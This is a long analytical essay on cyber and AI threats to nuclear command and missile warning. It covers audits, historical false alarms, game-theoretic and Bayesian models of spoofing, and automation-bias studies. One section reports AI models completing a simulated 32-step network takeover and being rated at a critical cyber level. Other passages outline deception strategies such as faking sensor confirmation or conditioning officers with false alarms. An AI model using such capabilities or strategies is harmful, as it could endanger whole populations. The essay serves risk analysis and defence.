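Five years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed cyber security tests of major weapons in development. Testers took control of systems "relatively easily" and worked largely undetected, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). In a passage quoted in Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), GAO thought the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without enough attention to cyber security. It also warned that the known flaws were probably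 a fraction of the total, since testing was limited. Lygaas reported for the trade outlet CyberScoop that in one test a weapon kept out remote users, though not insiders.

These findings do not apply directly to nuclear command, though writers on the subject often treat them as if they do. Weapons in development are full of new software and network links, while much of nuclear command is old and has few such links. The 2018 results are a better guide to what the replacements for current nuclear command systems could be like if the Pentagon builds them in the same way.

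Congress now requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand cyber attack, according to *Defense Primer*. The defence act for 2022 added an independent "failsafe" review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and their command and warning systems. These measures have probably narrowed the gap in testing that the board found, but few of the reviewers' findings are public.

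GAO's recent public work on nuclear forces deals mostly with cost and delay. Its annual assessment of weapon programmes, released in mid-2026, covers the satellites that will replace the current missile-warning constellation. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive* on the assessment, their sensors cost about $340 million more than planned, partly because of "software development complexity", and the first satellite was finished four months late. Delay keeps old equipment in use, and complex software leaves more to secure. GAO also says the NNSA is still at an early stage of identifying and reducing cyber risks to particular nuclear weapons.

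On 12 January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a more direct check, an audit of whether the Pentagon has effectively reduced cyber risks in "high-risk" nuclear command systems. The audit means that, thirteen years after the board's report, the Pentagon's own watchdog did not regard the matter as settled, though it doesn't imply that anyone has broken in.

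### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force. The squadron's five launch control centres regularly send each missile electronic queries about its condition, but the queries fell out of sync and jammed the system. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) cites an Air Force spokesman who said that one centre had apparently sent its queries out of turn. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem.

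Investigators suspected that a faulty circuit board caused the outage. The same type of part had failed at two other missile bases in the late 1990s, and inspectors found no evidence of sabotage (Pessin, *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, 2010). Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that backup systems could have fired them if necessary (*Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, 2010). They still thought the outage serious enough to notify President Obama, and they had the silos checked for signs of a break-in.

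This fault is evidence that one misbehaving component on a shared line could cut off 50 missiles, which is useful information for anyone with access, though it is no evidence that a hacker could do the same. The outage lasted 45 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile would take to arrive, so in a crisis the officers might have had to decide what the loss of contact meant before anyone had found the cause.

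### Secret access in a crisis

Lindsay (2019) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack each other's command systems. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) makes the best-known argument about the consequences, which is that this ability is hard to use for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on rivals knowing what a state could do to them, so that they back down. But a state that has secret access to a rival's command system can't use it as a threat, because the rival would then learn of the access and close it.

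Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a confrontation. A would lose 10 units of whatever it values by backing down, and 100 if B retaliated with nuclear weapons. A thinks standing firm carries a 20% chance of nuclear war. Its expected loss from standing firm is 20, so it backs down. B can do the same calculation, so it expects A to back down and stands firm.

Now suppose A has secretly entered B's command system and believes it could block retaliation four times out of five. Its expected loss falls to 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100), so it stands firm. B doesn't know this, so it still expects A to give way and stands firm too. They now run a risk of war that at least one of them would have avoided if both had known the same facts. If war follows and A is wrong about its access, it suffers the full retaliation it thought it could probably block.

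*A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, develops the idea formally. Its model, which it presents as a first step, starts from the game of chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve first.

The weak point in the example is A's confidence, because A stands firm only if it believes it can block retaliation more than half the time. If it expects to succeed only two times in five, its expected loss from standing firm is 12, and it backs down as before. Real attackers have good reason to doubt their chances, since they can't fully test their access without risking discovery, and their target may replace the relevant computer at any moment. Lindsay himself wrote in 2019 that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". Blocking retaliation also means cutting off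 every surviving weapon, including those on submarines. That looks close to impossible against Russia or the United States, but less so against a state with a few dozen missiles and only one or two ways of sending them orders.

Another objection is based on the record of past cyber operations. Joshua Rovner, drawing on research with Tyler Moore, argued that states use cyber capabilities in public and see little blowback. Buchanan (2017) rejected his argument in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*. Whoever is right about cyber operations in general, the public record contains no known case of the scenario at issue, in which one state disables another's nuclear command during a nuclear crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay themselves call this an "unusual contingency", and they think that people routinely exaggerate the danger of cyber war on its own. Their argument is still useful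 as a warning about an overconfident government, but it is much less convincing as a prediction about cautious ones.

### Espionage that looks like an attack

*Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) examines the risks that arise when nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars and communication links. In a conventional war, an enemy would have ordinary military reasons to attack these systems. The victim could mistake the attack for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it might conclude that it would soon lose the means to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and feel pressed to act while it still could, which he calls the "damage-limitation window".

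Defenders can mistake cyber espionage for preparation for an attack. To read the data on a warning network, a spy must first break in and install software, as a saboteur would. A technician who finds the software may be able to establish that it has only copied files so far, but often cannot determine what its owner planned to do with it next. The defenders will therefore judge intent largely by what they already believed about the other side. They would probably assume espionage when tensions are low, but might not during a war over Taiwan.

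NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that states are likely to find limited or reversible attacks on command systems attractive early in a crisis, because such attacks show resolve out of public view and bring a military advantage if fighting starts. American officials have tried to discourage them by saying that an attack on nuclear command would be highly escalatory, but this warning only helps if a rival knows which systems count as nuclear command. Cortino and Murphy add that an AI-enabled attack might interfere with parts of the system in a way that resembles an attack on the nuclear forces, and might carry a false signature that implicates someone else.

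Kroenig and Massa argue in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* that the theory rests on the false "use it or lose it" assumption that a state which fears losing its weapons will use them first. They point out that states have often used weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles without setting off a nuclear war, and they suggest that dual roles may even help deterrence. That last point has some force, because an enemy might spare a satellite if destroying it could bring a nuclear response.

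Kroenig and Massa's historical evidence fits Acton's case less well. It concerns bombers that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons and drop conventional ones, whereas Acton is concerned with a warning network whose owner discovers an intruder's software in it. The deterrent effect is also weak against spies, who expect to go unnoticed. Kroenig and Massa are more convincing about the final step to nuclear war, since a leader who finds an intruder still has little to gain from starting one. More likely, forces would go on higher alert and warning teams would trust their screens less, at the time when an error would be most dangerous.

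### What AI has changed by 2026

An attack on a large network involves many steps, and until recently most of them required skilled people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In its April 2026 evaluation, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to over 60%.

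In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole sequence. If every step must succeed on the first try and each does so 95% of the time, an attacker completes all 32 steps about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 98% a step, the attacker completes them about 52% of the time. These figures are only rough because real models can retry a failed step, but similar small gains can take a model from never finishing to finishing often without any dramatic change in skill.

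OpenAI went further in its *Path to Astra* of September 2026, which classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cyber security. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, reserved that level for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI made the classification itself. It limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

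A simulated range leaves out much of what protects a nuclear command network. The institute's range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The range was also designed to have a route to full control, while a real network may have no such route. An attacker on nuclear command would first have to get onto a closed network. The equipment there might be decades old and hardly appear in any public code or manual, and the attacker might have no copy to practise on. The term "well-defended" in OpenAI's definition may not imply this level of protection.

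The bigger change may be that more people can attack. The Defense Science Board's confidence in deterrence depended on top-tier attackers being few and having much to lose. An AI model that finds unknown flaws gives more people the skills that the board assigned to its middle tiers. It doesn't give them an insider at a missile base or years of access to a chip factory, so probably only a few states will remain in the top tiers. AI mostly lets those states attempt more with the same staff.

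The suppliers look more exposed than the command centres. Their office networks resemble the institute's range far more closely than a launch control centre does. Someone who steals designs from a supplier has time to study a system that they can't reach directly. The board reported that by 2013 the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of design information, including material that could reveal which processes were automated and which were controlled by people. In 2022 GAO found that gaps in oversight left the NNSA with little assurance that its subcontractors protected sensitive information.

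Defenders can use the same models, and because they own the code, they can search it for flaws that an outsider would have to find without seeing the code. Fixing a flaw is harder, because replacing software in a nuclear command system takes far longer than finding a fault in it.

There is no public evidence that an AI model, or anyone using one, has entered a nuclear command system. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that detected an intrusion would have good reason to keep it secret, and a successful intruder might go undetected.

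## Could a false warning lead to nuclear use?

A false warning could lead to nuclear use if a state's officers and leader believed it and the leader chose to fire before the supposed missiles landed. No state has launched nuclear weapons this way. American and Soviet warning systems have reported non-existent attacks several times, and people recognised the error each time. A deliberate deception would be harder to recognise than an accident, but few states have a reason to attempt one.

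### Who would want to fake an attack?

It is hard to see what a government would gain by convincing a nuclear-armed rival that missiles are on the way. The deception invites the rival to fire at whoever it thinks launched them. If the deception only partly works, the rival disperses its bombers and sends its submarines to sea, which makes its forces harder to destroy, and its technicians start looking for the weakness that let the false data in.

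An attacker with access to a rival's warning system would gain more by hiding a real strike than by faking one. A state that plans to destroy its rival's silo missiles must hit them before they launch, so every minute of delay in the warning helps. Only a government that had already decided on nuclear war would do this.

Faking an attack makes more sense for someone who expects another country to take the blame. A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. During the Cold War, strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would provoke an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape unharmed, as a catalyst does in a chemical reaction. Many thought the idea unworkable. James Johnson argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that it has become more plausible because a third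 party no longer needs its own nuclear weapons.

In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson describes two ways this might happen. A group might plant false data in the systems of two rival states at once, so that each blames the other. Or, at a tense moment, someone might flood social media and open mapping platforms with faked satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. The other state might strike first because it can't tell whether the images are real and its generals are pressing for action.

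The last step is weak because a government that doubts such images can photograph the launchers with its own satellites, raise its alert level or call the other government. Johnson accepts that a private assurance might end the crisis. His real example is also much milder than his scenarios. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then said that the story was fictitious. It is alarming that such a crude fake drew a veiled nuclear threat from a minister, but the threat fell far short of a launch order.

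A third party that used a false warning to start a large nuclear war would also suffer from it, because the war would wreck trade and harvests far beyond the countries fighting it. Investigators might still identify the culprit. These risks would probably deter most governments. The most likely exception is a state that expects to lose a war unless a nuclear-armed protector joins it, and that might therefore exaggerate or invent a threat to that protector.

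A terrorist group may have fewer inhibitions, especially if it hopes for an apocalypse or wants two of its enemies to destroy each other. But Johnson thinks an attack on warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, although he expects AI to make it easier. Such a group could more easily commit real violence and then spread forgeries. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a terrorist attack kills many people and raises tension between two nuclear-armed rivals, such as India and Pakistan. A propaganda campaign on social media then drives them towards war. This requires no access to a warning system, and it would make officers more likely to believe the next alarm.

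A state already at war might instead want to make its enemy distrust its own warning system. It could cause a series of false alarms, each too small to provoke a launch, until the enemy's officers learned to wait before responding, and then carry out a real strike. This is probably the most rational reason to fake an attack, because the deceiver benefits without anyone firing in response. It is still reckless, since it depends on frightened officers dismissing every false alarm in the middle of a war. A state with that much control over an enemy's warning system would probably do better to suppress the warning of the real strike.

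### How people have handled false warnings

No enemy caused any of the best-known false alarms, so they are evidence of how people handle false data, not of how likely spoofing is. They are also a biased sample, because historians would not have been able to study a false alarm that led to nuclear war.

Most false alarms end early. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers held 1,544 routine "missile display" conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. A "threat assessment" conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took place four times in 1979 and 1980. The highest level, a "missile attack" conference, includes the president, and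 nobody had ever called one.

One of the four followed a false radar report on 3 October 1979 of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told the adviser that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

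#### The simulated attack of November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. This false alarm is the closest historical parallel to a convincing spoof. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the display showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

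According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false warning of November 1979 came from a test on NORAD's computers. Software was simulating a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. The paper calls the more common account, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get the money for it. An intruder who was only trying out a tool inside a warning network could also set off a false warning by accident.

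SAC and the Pentagon were able to identify the error because they received some data directly from satellites and radars rather than through NORAD's computers. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained what happened in a memo to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at both places had noticed evidence inconsistent with a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had not detected any launches. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

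Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. At least ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD then got its separate test facility, which cost $16 million.

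The best-known story about the alarm of 9 November 1979 may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called back to say there were 2,200, then called a third time to cancel the alarm, one minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter. The Archive's 2012 collection dates these calls to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that exercise tapes caused the alarm. But three calls are hard to fit into the six minutes that alarm lasted, and the 1980 alarm began at 2:26 a.m., close to the time Gates gives.

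#### The failed chip of June 1980

That night SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose officers had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on the way. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles launched from submarines.

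Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that assembled these messages, and it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had dismissed the warning within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

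On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. This set off the alarm again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown later told Carter that technicians could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and installed a display that let its own officers see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts.

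The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. GAO officials told a congressional committee in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting bomber engines is many steps short of an attack but is still a reaction to an attack that was not happening. A competent deceiver would show every post the same numbers in a believable order, which would leave the officers with only one of their three reasons for doubt, that the sensors had detected no attack.

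#### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused Soviet warning satellites to signal that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. Shipler (2022) recounts the reasons Petrov later gave a journalist: he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles, Soviet radar had not detected any, and he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. He still put the odds of a real attack at about even.

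He made this judgement in a tense year. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018) show Soviet intelligence had been under orders since 1981 to look for preparations for a nuclear strike, and some senior officials feared a Western attack under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn. Petrov believed his superiors would have accepted a report of an attack. "Nobody would have said a word against it," he told the BBC thirty years later, in an interview that Arab News quotes.

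Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a retaliatory nuclear strike. That is possible, but nobody can know. Petrov had no authority to order a launch, and those who did would have had some minutes to consider the warning while the radars continued to show nothing. His best-known reason for doubting the warning was that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. A deceiver could easily defeat that reasoning by spoofing 500 missiles, provided they could sustain the spoof.

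#### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. To the radar crew, it could have been a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crew. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists still disagree about how seriously the Russian command took the warning.

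The sensor worked correctly in this case, and the failure was in passing on a message. A second type of sensor could not have helped much. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect single launches. The officers therefore could not have concluded much if the satellites had shown nothing.

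Warning satellites have so far been most useful for showing that nobody has launched, as Forden, Podvig and Postol pointed out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). Russia may now struggle to make that check. Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, reported in March 2025 that the country seemed to be down to three warning satellites, and in December that this part of the system was "not in good shape". A post of 1 January 2026 added that the satellites "may not be dead yet". With so few satellites, Russian officers would depend more on radar, and anyone trying to fake an attack would have fewer sensors to fool.

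### How much is agreement between two sensors worth?

Satellites and radars did not independently report the same false attack in any of these alarms. The lack of confirmation helped to stop the American alarms and Petrov's, so a successful spoof would have to fake that confirmation too.

Suppose a state has two independent sensors. Each detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 hour out of 10,000, or about once every fourteen months. In calm times, the chance of an attack in any hour is 1 in 10 million. Both sensors now report an attack in the same hour.

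In 100 million such hours, there would be 10 attacks, and both sensors would detect 9.8 of them (10 × 0.99 × 0.99). Both would give a false alarm by coincidence in only 1 hour (100 million ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000). So when both sensors give a warning, the chance that the attack is real is 91% (9.8 ÷ 10.8).

If there is also a 1 in a million chance each hour of a spoof that triggers both sensors at once, this adds 100 false warnings, and the share of warnings that are real falls to 9%. The table also gives the figures for a crisis in which the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each hour.

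| Situation | Real warnings in 100 million hours | False warnings from both sensors | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no spoofing | 9.8 | 1 | 9.8 ÷ 10.8 = 91% |
| Calm, joint spoof in 1 hour per million | 9.8 | 101 | 9.8 ÷ 110.8 = 9% |
| Crisis, no spoofing | 98,010 | 1 | 98,010 ÷ 98,011 = over 99.99% |
| Crisis, joint spoof in 1 hour per 1,000 | 98,010 | 99,901 | 98,010 ÷ 197,911 = about 50% |

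A joint spoof with a chance of 1 in a million per hour would happen about once in 114 years, 100 times as often as two independent errors would coincide. Better sensors would hardly help, because nearly all the false warnings come from the spoof. Even if both sensors caught every attack and never gave a false alarm of their own, only 9% of calm-weather warnings (10 ÷ 110) would be real.

The same arithmetic applies without enemy interference if one AI model fuses the two data streams and gives officers a single verdict. An error in the model then has the same effect as spoofing both sensors. If the model wrongly reports an attack in 1 hour per million, the chance that a reported attack is real falls back to about 9%, however good the satellites and radars are. Experience would probably not reveal the problem in time, since a model with that error rate has a 92% chance of running for ten years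 without a false report. Separate sensor displays, like those that exposed the error in 1979, would guard against this.

The real probabilities are unknown, and the chance of a spoof is the most uncertain. It would also rise during a crisis, because anyone who wanted to start a war with a false warning would wait for a time of high tension. A real attack is more likely then too, so both explanations for a warning become more plausible at the same time. An officer assessing a warning during a crisis could honestly report a 50% chance that the country was under attack, and the leader would have a few minutes to decide how to respond.

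### Alerts that a rival can see

A false warning can do harm even if nobody comes close to launching. Forces react to a possible attack by protecting themselves, as Strategic Air Command did in 1980 when its bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater called this prudent, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape incoming missiles. But a rival who sees the aircraft preparing to take off may not know why.

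Suppose a false alarm leads country A to raise its alert level. Country B detects the activity and, fearing an attack, readies its own missiles. A's officers then see B preparing to launch, which seems to confirm the original warning. They would probably treat B's preparations as independent evidence, even though A's own alert prompted them. A deceiver might therefore need to spoof only one sensor, because B's reaction would supply the rest of the confirmation.

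After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert in their own warning data and start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defense official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to President Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

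An alert can also continue after officers have decided that the warning was false. In June 1980 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after that decision and stayed up for several hours. SAC later told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. This check makes an unnecessary alert less likely but leaves the bombers less time to escape a real attack.

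During a NATO exercise in November 1983, American intelligence photographed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at a base in East Germany, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the senior American air intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended without incident. His restraint prevented a cycle of alerts and counter-alerts, although he did not know how frightened some Soviet officials were.

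Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American false alarms, found the record less reassuring than Brown had. He argued that officials might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. That seems right. The United States took its bombers off routine nuclear alert in 1991, so a false alarm on a quiet day would probably set fewer forces in motion now. But in a crisis, more forces would already be armed and ready, and the rival would be watching them more closely.

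A direct line to the rival is the obvious way to interrupt such a sequence. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on special messages for nuclear emergencies, in a protocol that may have stayed secret until 2013. A government can call to explain why its bombers are moving, but it can't prove on the call that the explanation is true, because a government planning an attack would give the same one.

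### Warnings that nobody believes

Frequent false alarms can also make people slow to accept a true one. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. He was worried about carelessness, but familiarity with false alarms could also lead an officer to assume that the next one was another fault.

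The crews handled false data well in June 1980, but Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. An attacker could deliberately create false data before launching. Officers would then be searching for its source while real missiles were in the air, and they would have good reason to think that the new tracks were also false.

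Doubt about a warning can keep an officer from responding even if nobody has spoofed anything. In the invented example, an officer who believes that a joint spoof is possible should put the chance of a real attack in calm times at 9%, and should wait. Waiting usually avoids a catastrophe, but about one warning in eleven is real, and the silo missiles may then be lost. Better discipline can't remove this risk, because the officer is reasoning correctly from the available information.

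Doubt about warnings weakens deterrence to the extent that deterrence depends on a quick response. An enemy who thought that American officers would spend ten minutes arguing about whether to trust their screens might think it had a better chance of destroying the silo missiles. It would still have to expect retaliation from submarines, so the loss for the United States is probably modest. A state with a small arsenal on land is in a worse position, because it may lose its weapons if it doubts its warnings, and one convincing spoof may be enough to start a war if it trusts them.

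## Does human control help if the human sees the same false data?

The argument from deception to human control runs as follows:

1. An adversary can deceive AI-assisted early warning.
2. That deception could lead a state to use nuclear weapons.
3. A human can notice or withstand a deception that the machine cannot.
4. Therefore a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The first two premises have enough support to take seriously, but the third is more doubtful. The president and the officers who brief him learn about an attack largely from the system that the adversary has deceived, and a person who sees false data may be no harder to fool than the software that produced it.

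The third premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion. People can reject true warnings as well as false ones, so human control reduces the risk only if people catch more errors than they introduce. And the argument covers only false attacks. If an adversary hides a real attack, nobody calls the president to make a decision.

### What a person can add

An officer judging a warning knows things that no sensor records, such as whether the two governments are close to war or in the middle of trade talks. If there is no crisis, a mass attack should seem odd to him, however perfect the tracks on his screen. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubt that software would be worse at this. They argue in *Algorithmic Stability* that wars between states are rare, so a model trained on past crises would treat war as an unlikely explanation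 for new data. They acknowledge that this depends on the training data. A warning model trained on thousands of simulated attacks might not treat war as unlikely, because its data would contain far more nuclear wars than have actually happened.

A person can also look for information outside the warning system by telephoning a radar station, finding out whether the rival leader is still appearing in public, or calling the rival government. In November 1979, officers rejected a false warning of attack because they could see data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

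People and models make different mistakes, so an attacker who has to fool both has a harder job. The small, coordinated changes that push a model over its threshold would not mislead an officer looking at the raw readings. Tiredness or deference to rank can mislead the officer but has no effect on the model. The advantage of having both disappears if the officer sees only the model's output.

A person who can't tell whether a warning is false can still wait. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a false alarm anyway. Engineers could also make a machine wait, with a rule that forbids any launch before a nuclear detonation, but a person can wait for a reason that nobody thought to write down. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. This should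 make a leader somewhat more reluctant to fire, which may also help.

The last reason is accountability. Someone who expects to answer for a decision has a motive to check it. But accountability can also encourage mistakes, because a duty officer may fear blame for missing a real attack more than blame for passing on a false one. Accountability also supports human control without the third premise. One can hold that only a person may choose to kill millions of people, even if a machine would be fooled less often. That moral argument doesn't depend on whether spoofing is a threat.

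### What an independent source is worth

Suppose a president receives a warning during a crisis and thinks a real attack and a spoof are equally likely. An aide then checks a second source, which confirms the warning 95% of the time in a real attack and 5% of the time in a spoof. If the deception has reached the second source too, that source also confirms a spoofed warning 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

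| How often a spoof also reaches the second source | Chance of a real attack if the source confirms | Chance of a real attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 5% |
| Four times in ten | 70% | 8% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the president has learned nothing from the second source, whether it is another sensor, an experienced general reading the same screen or the president's own eyes. Ten officers looking at the same false display provide no more independent evidence than one. A human therefore adds protection against deception only to the extent that he or she has information from a source the adversary has not reached.

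The middle row, in which the adversary sometimes reaches the source, is perhaps more realistic. Such a source is much worse than a fully independent one at confirming an attack (70% against 95%) but almost as good at casting doubt on it (8% against 5%). A president who fears a faked attack should therefore give more weight to a source that fails to confirm the warning than to one that confirms it.

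Doubt alone doesn't have the same effect. An officer who distrusts the machine, but has no other information, might reject half of its warnings at random. He would stop half of the false ones and half of the true ones, so the warnings he passed on would be as likely to be false as before. This might still be worth doing, because a mistaken launch is so much worse than a late one, but it wouldn't help him tell false warnings from true ones.

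### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten real rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

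In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether its advice would be right. Participants could then change their answers, and did so 23% of the time.

People with a middling familiarity with AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated probability of doing so was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. An index that also counted knowledge and experience of AI showed a similar pattern, with the probability rising from 20% to 25% and then falling to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time,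 compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

These figures measure how often people deferred to the machine, not how often they were wrong to do so, because some of its advice was right. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The finding that people relied on the machine most when they were bad at the task seems the most worrying for nuclear warning, because no warning officer has ever practised on a real attack.

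Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Both groups failed to take up correct advice in about 45% of all trials, although some of those people may have been confident in their first answer.

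This result gives some support to human control. Cadets receive training in AI and in military decisions, but the experiment couldn't show that the training caused the result. It also tested only one of the two forms of automation bias, following bad advice. The other is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, which is the relevant error for software such as Northrop's false-track filter.

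A reliable warning system may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Officers whose model has been correct for ten years have good reason to think that checking it is a waste of time.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

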